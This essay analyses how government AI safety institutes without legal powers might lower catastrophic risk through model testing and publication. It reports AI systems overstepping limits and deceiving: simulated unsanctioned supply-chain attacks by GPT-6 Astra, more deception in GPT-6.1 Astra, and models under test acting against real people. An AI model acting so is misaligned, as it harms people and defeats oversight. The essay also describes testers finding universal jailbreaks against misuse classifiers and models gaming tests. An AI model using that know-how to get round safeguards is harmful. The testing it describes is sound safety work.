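# How government AI safety institutes without legal powers over developers might reduce catastrophic risk

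## What these institutes are and what a theory of change has to show

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI systems and study the dangers they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed, as did India in 2025, and the European Union gave similar work to its AI Office. Except in the case of the AI Office, no law obliges companies to do what these bodies ask.

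A non-regulatory institute has a public safety mission, but it cannot make a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) hand over a model or change it, and it cannot block a model's release. Governments still hope that such institutes will lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large and hard-to-reverse harm from mass-casualty weapons, a major cyberattack, or loss of human control over AI. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how an institute's work affects decisions made by others.

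### Why governments built them

The British AI Safety Institute was the template for the others. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned into the institute. The release of ChatGPT had surprised ministers, and they gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

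Ministers gave two main reasons for testing models inside government. First, developers ran their own safety tests, but they followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, some tests require secret information. To find out whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, testers have to know what real help would look like, and governments hold much of that knowledge. The second reason is probably stronger, because a well-funded university laboratory could test models independently but could not give its staff security clearance.

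In 2023 the White House persuaded the leading AI companies to let the government test new models before release, and the American institute was set up to design and run the tests (Reich 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich calls "couch change". Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked there until January 2025 on loan from the university, at no cost to the government.

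In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

### What an evaluation is

The institutes' main work is testing. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They start from a harm, such as a cyberattack, and build tasks that represent its stages, such as breaking into a simulated network. They give the model the tools a real attacker would have and compare its score with those of earlier models or human experts. They may also test how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, which are the measures a developer puts around a model to stop harmful use. Testing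 done before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment testing.

The British institute's founding paper set out four areas for such tests: dual-use capabilities, including help with weapons or cybercrime; societal impacts, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model fails to break into a test network, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time, and a more determined user might succeed. The UK government acknowledged at the start that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or confirm that its safeguards work. It said its institute would not label any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

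What testers can learn also depends on their access to the model. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish black-box access, where testers can only send queries and read answers, from white-box access, where they can examine the model's internals. They add that it matters whether testers see the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour. A company that grants access voluntarily usually decides both the type of access and the stage at which it is given, so two institutes that have each "tested the model" may know quite different amounts about it.

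### Three traits, three functions

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes share three traits. The institutes are technical bodies within government, their mandate is the safety of advanced AI rather than all government work on AI, and they have no regulatory powers.

On this account, the institutes' lack of legal powers is partly a design choice. Regulators need procedures, appeals and political backing, and Araujo and colleagues think that not having regulatory powers helped the institutes stay small and quick and avoid fights over an economically important industry. Their technical focus may also have helped them recruit. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. This is a fair argument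 for starting without powers but a weaker one for never acquiring them, since it offers little guidance on what an institute should do when a developer disagrees with its findings.

Araujo and colleagues identify three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations are part of all three. Research covers new tests and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting). Work on standards ranges from draft guidance, such as the American text on managing misuse risk, to contributions to formal rules. Cooperation means linking governments, companies and academics, including through the international network of institutes that began work in November 2024. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, summarise an expert workshop whose participants arrived at much the same roles. The mix varies a good deal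 by country. Japan's institute, for example, announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would build on tests from elsewhere.

### The powers they lack

Compulsory power is the legal authority to make a developer do something. It can be a power to obtain a model, to require changes to it, or to stop its release. The phrase "no regulatory powers" groups these three together, although in practice a government body can have one without the others.

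At Bletchley, developers agreed to submit new models for testing, but by May 2024 a committee of MPs had found that the institute could not get access to some of them before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In a statement carried by Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, the MPs called on the next government to publicly name the companies that held back, which was about the only sanction available.

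Access improved, then broke down again in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The companies' goodwill had little to do with the interruption, though it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026) because the US government changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain had no legal means of ending the interruption itself.

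Companies do have reasons to cooperate. Reich says outside tests let them say that they aren't the only ones judging their own work, and may help them if a disaster leads to lawsuits. Araujo and colleagues add that a government can encourage cooperation by hinting at tougher rules to come. These reasons did not outweigh a request from the developers' own government.

A power to require changes matters once testers have access to a model and have found a flaw. Without it, the developer may release the model unchanged even if the institute is right. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised UK AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when government and company safety assessments differ.

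The power to stop a release is the bluntest of the three, and the American case shows that a state can hold it while its institute does not. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A month later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither action used any power belonging to CAISI.

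The table shows what each institute has. Most of the funding figures date from 2024 and come from the survey by Araujo and colleagues. The later British figure comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Body | Can obtain a model | Can require changes | Can stop a release | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
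| UK AISI | No | No | No | About £100m to 2030 (2024 figure); a further £120m announced October 2026 | Dozens of researchers (2024) |
| US CAISI | No | No | No, though other parts of government can | $10m for 2024/25 | About a dozen (2024) |
| Japan | No | No | No | Unclear | – |
| South Korea | No | No, though the ministry can order corrections | No | – | – |
| Singapore | No | No | No | $37m at set-up (2022) | – |
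| Canada | No | No | No | C$50m (2024) | – |
| India | No | No | No | – | – |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | €46.5m at set-up | – |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates AI companies directly, but the science ministry holds the powers to investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. The country's AI safety institute gives technical support and has no regulatory powers. The division is similar in the United States, where the government can take a model offline but the institute cannot. The EU AI Office combines the two roles and, as Variengien and Martinet note, can request information from model providers and apply sanctions.

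Britain is the hard case because it has had no legal powers over AI developers, and most of them have been based elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause is only a proposal, and the power to inspect companies would not let the government stop them.

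These differences affect how an institute can influence developers. If its government also has a regulator that can give developers orders, the institute can brief that regulator. If not, it has to persuade the developers themselves or someone they depend on.

### The chain that every route has to complete

A theory of change sets out the causal steps by which an organisation's work is meant to lead to the outcome it wants, and the assumptions behind each step. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlines its own on its website, where it describes working with developers and other governments to affect how AI is developed and to shape policy. In an April 2026 answer, a minister described the role more narrowly, saying that the institute builds an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

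Both versions leave out most of the steps. An institute might warn a developer in private, publish its results, help to write a technical standard or advise a bank on what to demand from its supplier. Whichever it does, four things have to happen:

1. The institute learns something true that others would not have learned.
2. The knowledge reaches someone able to act on it.
3. That party acts differently as a result.
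4. The act lowers catastrophic risk.

The chain fails if any step fails. Suppose each step is 70 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. All four then happen about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An institute gets many attempts, and if ten findings had those odds independently, the chance that at least one would complete the chain is about 94 per cent. The findings are unlikely to be independent, though, because a company that has decided to release a model whatever the testers say will ignore all of them for that same reason.

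The events of late November 2026 are a useful test of the chain. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read passages from the letter to MPs the next day. In those passages, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

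The knowledge reached someone with authority, the Prime Minister, and he acted. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The first and last links in the chain are weaker than the middle. Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from the institute and from talks with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of which had said that intervention was needed. He might have heard much the same without the letter, though perhaps with less trust in it, because the companies have interests of their own. To lower risk, he asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The announcement did not oblige anyone to change a model, though it may lead to something that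 does.

### What would have happened anyway

The phrase "that others would not have learned" matters because an institute's effect is the difference between the level of catastrophic risk without it and the level with it. Nobody can measure either level directly, and the world without the institute does not exist, so any estimate has to come from an argument about who else would have done the work.

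If an institute had not found a flaw, the developer's own staff might have, or an independent evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research, or another country's institute. Often someone would have found it later, so the institute's contribution is finding it sooner. Three weeks' warning matters a great deal if the model would be released within those weeks, but very little if it is still in training. The strongest case that institutes add something is probably their tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which few others could have run.

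How valuable an institute looks also depends on what it is compared with. One that fixes a few serious flaws a year looks valuable compared with having no institute. It might look weak compared with a regulator that could demand those fixes, unless one agrees with Araujo and colleagues that lacking such powers helped keep institutes quick and out of political fights. It could also be compared with a different safety programme funded with the same money. People who disagree about these institutes are often making different comparisons. An institute can also do harm if a test that finds nothing leads a developer or a minister to relax when they should not.

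Output is therefore weak evidence that an institute reduces risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI highly effective and point out that it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. That is good evidence of skill, but showing that the tests lowered risk would require knowing how many of the flaws the developers had already found, how many they fixed, and whether the fixes held up against a determined attacker. An institute controls how many models it tests and how many reports it publishes, but not what anyone does next, so it can double its output without gaining any influence.

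### Ranking the evidence

Some kinds of evidence reach further along the chain than others. From strongest to weakest:

1. A documented change to a release or a safeguard. The record shows that the institute reported a problem, that the developer then delayed, restricted or altered the model, and ideally that someone retested it and found the problem gone.
2. A statement by the developer that it changed something because of the institute's work, without enough detail for outsiders to check. The company knows what it did, but it also gains from appearing responsive.
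3. A decision by someone with a hold over developers, such as a legislature or a large customer, that draws on the institute's findings. This can matter more than a single fix, but its effect on any model is still to come.
4. Use of the institute's methods by others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. Better tools elsewhere may produce findings elsewhere, which then have to complete the chain themselves.
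5. Output: models tested, papers published, flaws counted.
6. A statement of intent, such as a mission, a memorandum or a summit pledge. The Bletchley agreement on testing belongs here, and some developers had departed from it within about six months.

The kinds of evidence are ordered by how much they can establish, not by how much good was done, and the strongest kind is also the hardest to get. As Reich describes them, the US institute's agreements with companies governed when it could share information about its tests. Developers also have little reason to publicize a dangerous flaw they have just fixed. Some successes are therefore likely to go unreported, but so are cases in which a developer listened and changed nothing, which is a good reason not to assume success when there is no public evidence.

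Even when a fix is well documented, showing that it reduced catastrophic risk takes argument, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to count the ones an institute prevented. People can check whether the flaw opened a plausible path to very large harm, and whether fixing it blocked that path or merely sent attackers to another model with the same weakness.

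## Finding flaws that developers then choose to fix

The most direct way for an institute to lower risk is to tell a developer about a dangerous flaw and have the developer repair it. No minister, customer or standards committee has to do anything. As an argument, this route needs four premises:

1. The developer gives the institute enough access to test the model properly.
2. The institute finds a serious flaw that the developer had missed, or would have found too late.
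3. The developer fixes the flaw at its own cost, although nobody can make it do so.
4. The fix makes a catastrophe less likely.

There is decent evidence that institutes find flaws and that developers fix them, at least when the fixes are easy. The institutes' access to models is less assured than it looked a year ago, and it is hardest to show that the fixes reduce catastrophic risk.

### How a voluntary test runs

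Before looking for flaws, an institute makes an agreement with the developer. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by UK AISI's director at the time, mentions British government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute. Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a partnership with it in May 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

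The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how the institute tests a model before launch. Staff design the experiments and draft the report's format before the model arrives, because the gap between a finished model and its launch is short. They begin with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If those tests find something worrying, staff spend another week or two building tests by hand. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of work with outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers. The institute called this scheme a work in progress. Under it, a developer who hands over a model ten days before launch will get little more than the automated tests.

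Besides the finished product, the institute asked for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the surrounding safeguards. Otherwise testers can't easily distinguish a model that is unable to help with a weapon from one that declines to. The institute also wanted to see the company's internal results and talk to its testers.

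To protect developers' secrets, the institute gives each company and each exercise a code name and limits who can see the material. It also wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, since a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. After testing, the institute reports to the developer in private, before the launch if there is time. The developer decides what to do, and ideally the institute tests again.

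### What developers say they fixed

The British and American institutes ran their first joint tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release and published reports on them that November and December. This showed that two governments could test a company's model together on a commercial timetable. Detailed accounts of repairs followed on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the institutes had found and what the company had done about it.

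In one of these cases, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

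CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but tested the released version, so OpenAI's own checks had not stopped the product from being released with the flaws CAISI found. This is about the strongest public evidence that an institute found something a developer had missed, although it does not prove it.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025, its testers tried to get past the safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so testers could keep trying.

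The two teams met about once a week while UK AISI tested the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and UK AISI tested them again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and changed how it enforced its policies in response to others. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for forbidden content. By the end, UK AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

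Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both institutes tested several versions and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually. In one case it decided that a patch wouldn't be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. That probably took more work than any other repair that a developer has publicly traced to an institute's finding.

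These accounts come close to the strongest kind of evidence, a documented change followed by a retest. They describe the problem and the response, and in OpenAI's case the institute repeatedly checked the response. The institutes also publicly supported the accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to both companies' posts, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, called the improvements concrete.

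The companies wrote these accounts, though, and chose what to include. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to a fix, or whether it chose to leave any of the problems unfixed. Some of the flaws would have been found without UK AISI, since OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. Others might never have mattered, because UK AISI's testers had tools and information that no attacker would have, and OpenAI says that outsiders would have found certain failures much harder to reach.

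In spring 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. Within six hours, its testers had a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The public therefore doesn't know how effective the updates were. A regulator could have told OpenAI to wait for a retest, but UK AISI could only report that it hadn't managed to do one.

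### When the fix would be expensive

All of these repairs were much easier for developers than holding back a product. The harder test of a voluntary system is whether a developer will delay or cancel a launch because of an institute's findings. There seems to be no public case of this. It may have happened in private, since companies rarely explain delays, but the delays that developers have explained were based on their own findings.

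The clearest comparison is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's own standards in the company's internal alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The model showed more deception and had trouble staying within what it was permitted to do.

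On the same day, UK AISI published the results of its own pre-release tests on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) found that the model attempted cyberattacks nobody had asked for, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) All the attacks were simulated, and the testers had turned off the classifiers that normally block such actions so they could see what the model would try without them.

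OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although both had trouble staying within limits. It may have treated them differently because the later model was worse, or because it trusted its classifiers to contain the earlier one. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, including those the model takes on its own. The institute's tests may also have led OpenAI to examine the next model more closely, but OpenAI attributed its decision to hold that model back to its own tests.

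Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would hold back a new model for at least six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for a model of that ability. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei presented both decisions as the company's own judgement.

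The institutes may deserve more credit for that episode. Misuse classifiers are the same kind of defence that CAISI and UK AISI had attacked for Anthropic in 2025. A company that has watched government testers break its classifiers may well set itself a higher standard next time. If the institutes helped to raise that standard, their influence would be larger than any list of fixes shows. This is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

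Some outside experts were uneasy about leaving these decisions to the companies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

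Engineers can often strengthen a weak filter in days or weeks. Fixing a model that deceives people or ignores its limits may take much deeper work and might not succeed, and the safe course in the meantime may be to keep the model off the market. If so, relying on developers to fix flaws voluntarily works best when the flaws are easy to fix, and the flaws most relevant to losing control of AI probably aren't.

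### Whether the fixes lower catastrophic risk

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent put its users at risk. An attacker who exploited them widely could have done a lot of damage, but they were closer to an ordinary software security problem than to a catastrophe. The case is good evidence of CAISI's skill and OpenAI's speed, but it provides little evidence about the risk of very large harm.

The biological safeguards are more directly connected to catastrophic risk. They are meant to stop a model from giving someone who wants to cause mass casualties the knowledge they lack. Strengthening them blocks that path to disaster if the model could have supplied the knowledge and the person has no equally good source elsewhere.

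Fixing a flaw in one model reduces risk less if attackers can use another model instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, and UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap in biology is similar, a fix to the strongest closed model protects against its newest abilities for several months. That can still be worth having, because defenders can use the time, but the gain is temporary and the institute has to repeat the work with the next model.

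The fixes do not remove every vulnerability. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. The fixes mostly raise the skill and patience an attacker needs. That should stop many people of moderate ability but few well-funded experts, so the benefit depends on which group one worries about. For a biological attack, the larger group may well be people with some training and no state support. In that case, the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic probably lowered the risk somewhat, though any estimate of how much would be guesswork.

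### Why companies agree to be tested

Developers get skilled work for free. The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, part of which pays specialists to spend months trying to break commercial products. OpenAI says outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss.

Developers also benefit from what governments know about security. Anthropic points to governments' experience in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how).

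Another motive is reputation, one of those Reich describes. OpenAI says the work builds trust in its systems and links it to wider adoption of AI. Anthropic includes tests by UK AISI and CAISI in its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments.

The last reason companies cooperate is to avoid tougher rules. If those rules come anyway, a company that has cooperated will have helped to educate the people who write them. OpenAI presents this as a benefit to governments, saying that hands-on experience helps them develop technically grounded best practices.

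These motives fit the record quite well. When outsiders could exploit a flaw, the company and the institute both want it fixed, so the company has good reason to give the institute access. Their interests conflict when a finding is a reason not to launch. A developer might accept a delay to protect its reputation or because its own staff insist, but the institute's free expertise would not make up for launching a quarter late.

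### The loss of access in September 2026

None of these motives helps much if the developer's own government objects. On 9 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left UK AISI out of a model's pre-release tests. The company gave no reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

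*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two signs that the US government was involved. Anthropic had announced that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. Earlier in the year, the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

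On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the request the next day. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model because the developers were American. UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or American reviewers had gone first.

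The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times, developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble at home.

A seventeen-day hold matters because developers set the schedule for pre-deployment testing, and even the institute's quickest round of tests takes one to two weeks. If the hold covered the models launched on 22 September, as Kelly reports, the public had been using them for nearly three weeks by the time it ended. UK AISI could still look for flaws and report them, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that testing after release can be useful, but any dangerous ability would already have been available to users.

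The loss to global safety may have been smaller than the loss to Britain, because the White House still wanted American agencies to review the models. If CAISI and the other American agencies would have found the same flaws, the developers could have fixed them without British help. But the agencies might have missed some flaws that a second team with its own methods could have caught. The British and American testers found different things in 2025.

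Testing an American model in London requires the consent of the company and, in practice, of the US government, and Britain controls neither. Some politicians want a British law that compels access. Such a law would give the institute more leverage over a reluctant company, but it would help less if the US government objected. A developer facing conflicting British and American legal demands would have to disobey one of them, and most of its staff, computers and customers may be in the United States.

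### The price of depending on access

Testing dangerous systems carries some risk. In July 2026, models being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, although the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Depending on developers for access can also weaken an institute's independence over time. An institute that needs a company's permission to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. It might soften a sentence in a public report, accept a narrow test, or agree that a weakness is less serious than its staff believe. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because they couldn't compare the published report with the harsher one the institute would otherwise have written.

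The public evidence is mildly reassuring. UK AISI published its unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, in the middle of the 17 days, when it needed OpenAI's goodwill more than usual. An institute intent on pleasing developers would have waited. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the institute's critical findings about its predecessor, Mythos 5. IBTimes UK notes that the company did not link the two, and the American restrictions are a better explanation. Still, staff at a smaller institute could conclude from that sequence that a developer might respond to criticism of one model by withholding the next.

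Developers also have other testers to choose from. Anthropic has embedded METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture inside the company with what CyberScoop describes as "employee-like access" to its models. That may well be good for safety, since people who work inside a company can see things that a visiting government team can't. But it also lets a developer tired of an institute's criticism drop the institute and still truthfully tell the public that outsiders test its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and want it to do more work that doesn't depend on seeing models early.

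## Publishing findings so that others act on them

An institute that reports a flaw in private depends on the developer to do something about it. By publishing, it can reach people who might act when the developer won't. The argument for publishing has four premises:

1. The institute's measurement is valid.
2. The institute can publish it without teaching dangerous people something useful.
3. An audience with power over the developer notices and uses that power.
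4. The developer responds by lowering the risk and not by hiding it.

A published finding can work as a warning even if the developer changes nothing. If an institute shows that AI models can now break into well-defended networks, for example, a hospital can patch its servers. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 that publication works as a warning is considerably stronger than the evidence that it works as pressure on developers. Institutes usually attempt both with the same document, so it is easy to credit one with the success of the other.

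### Who might act

Ministers have the most power. They can propose laws, allocate money and summon chief executives, and they are more likely to trust an institute inside their own government than a campaign group. But they have little time, and those outside the United States have authority over few of the companies concerned.

Security agencies and defenders (the people who run networks and the companies that make their software) need to know what an attacker can now do, how quickly and at what price. They have little power over developers, but they don't need much to act on this information.

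Customers could penalise a developer by buying from a rival, and investors could do so by selling their shares. To do that, they need comparable findings about named models, which institutes seldom publish. Large buyers can also write safety conditions into contracts, though this has its own difficulties.

Voters act slowly and through politicians, and few will ever read a technical report. But AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when Anthropic withheld a model from UK AISI in September 2026, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the Prime Minister about it in the Commons. Anthropic's refusal to have the model tested was a simple enough story to reach Parliament within days. An institute could draw similar attention by routinely publishing which models it had not received.

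### When a company gives in to publicity

A simple rule captures most of the argument about pressure. A company fixes a publicised flaw when the fix costs less than the chance of a penalty multiplied by the loss that the penalty would bring:

C < p × L

Here C is the cost of the fix, p is the chance that someone penalises the company for leaving the flaw in place, and L is what the company would then lose. The penalty could be a fine, a cancelled contract or the departure of valued staff. Publication works mainly by raising p.

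Suppose a penalty would cost a company £50 million (all figures here are invented). While a flaw is secret, the chance of a penalty is 0.2 per cent, so ignoring the flaw has an expected cost of £100,000. After an institute publishes the flaw, the chance rises to 5 per cent and the expected cost to £2.5 million. The company could instead conceal the flaw, for example by training the model to pass the published test without fixing it. If this costs £50,000 and cuts the chance of a penalty to 1 per cent, the expected total cost is £550,000.

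| What the company does (all figures invented) | Flaw in a filter | Flaw that requires a delayed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes it | £200,000 | £300m |
| Ignores it while it is secret | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Ignores it after publication | £2.5m | £2.5m |
| Conceals it after publication | £550,000 | £550,000 |

In the filter case, publication shifts the company's cheapest choice from ignoring the flaw to fixing it. In the delayed-launch case, publication makes things worse, because the cheapest choice shifts from ignoring the flaw to concealing it. With a 5 per cent chance of a penalty, a company that cared only about money would delay the launch only if the penalty would cost it more than £6 billion. A week of bad press rarely costs that much. Exclusion from a large market or an order to withdraw the product might, but institutes can impose neither.

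The rule leaves out people inside the company who would do almost anything to fix a dangerous flaw because they don't want to cause a disaster. Frontier developers employ a fair number of them, and publishing a finding can help them argue for a fix. But if a policy works only when these people win the argument, publicity isn't really the reason it works.

### Evidence from factories

The best evidence that publicity can improve safety comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about facilities it had fined $40,000 or more. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $41,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger fine. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) therefore treats press releases near the cutoff as if OSHA had assigned them at random.

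Johnson found that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same area and industry complied with the rules substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Duke University, where Johnson worked, gave the improvement at other facilities as 73 per cent. In slides on the study, Johnson (2022) reports that similar workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved three-quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected every one of them.

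The equivalent in AI would be other developers tightening their safeguards after an institute publicly criticised one of them. That would be more valuable than a single fix at one company, but anyone who looked only at the criticised company would miss it.

Under a 1986 US law, manufacturing plants that make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical have to report how much of it they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases across the country fell by nearly half in about a decade.

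Some of that fall did not reflect lower emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always register the large drops that companies reported. Bennear (2008) estimated that as much as 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants whose use of a chemical had fallen below the reporting threshold. A company under pressure to improve a number can do so without improving what it measures, and this risk applies directly to anyone who publishes scores on AI safety tests.

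These companies also faced a regulator. OSHA issued a press release about a workplace only after inspecting it and proposing a large penalty, and it could inspect neighbouring workplaces next. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, said in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that "you have to get a big penalty to get a press release", and he doubted that the effect would last. Chemical plants reported their emissions because the law required it. The factory studies therefore show only what publicity adds to enforcement, and UK AISI can neither fine a company nor require it to report anything.

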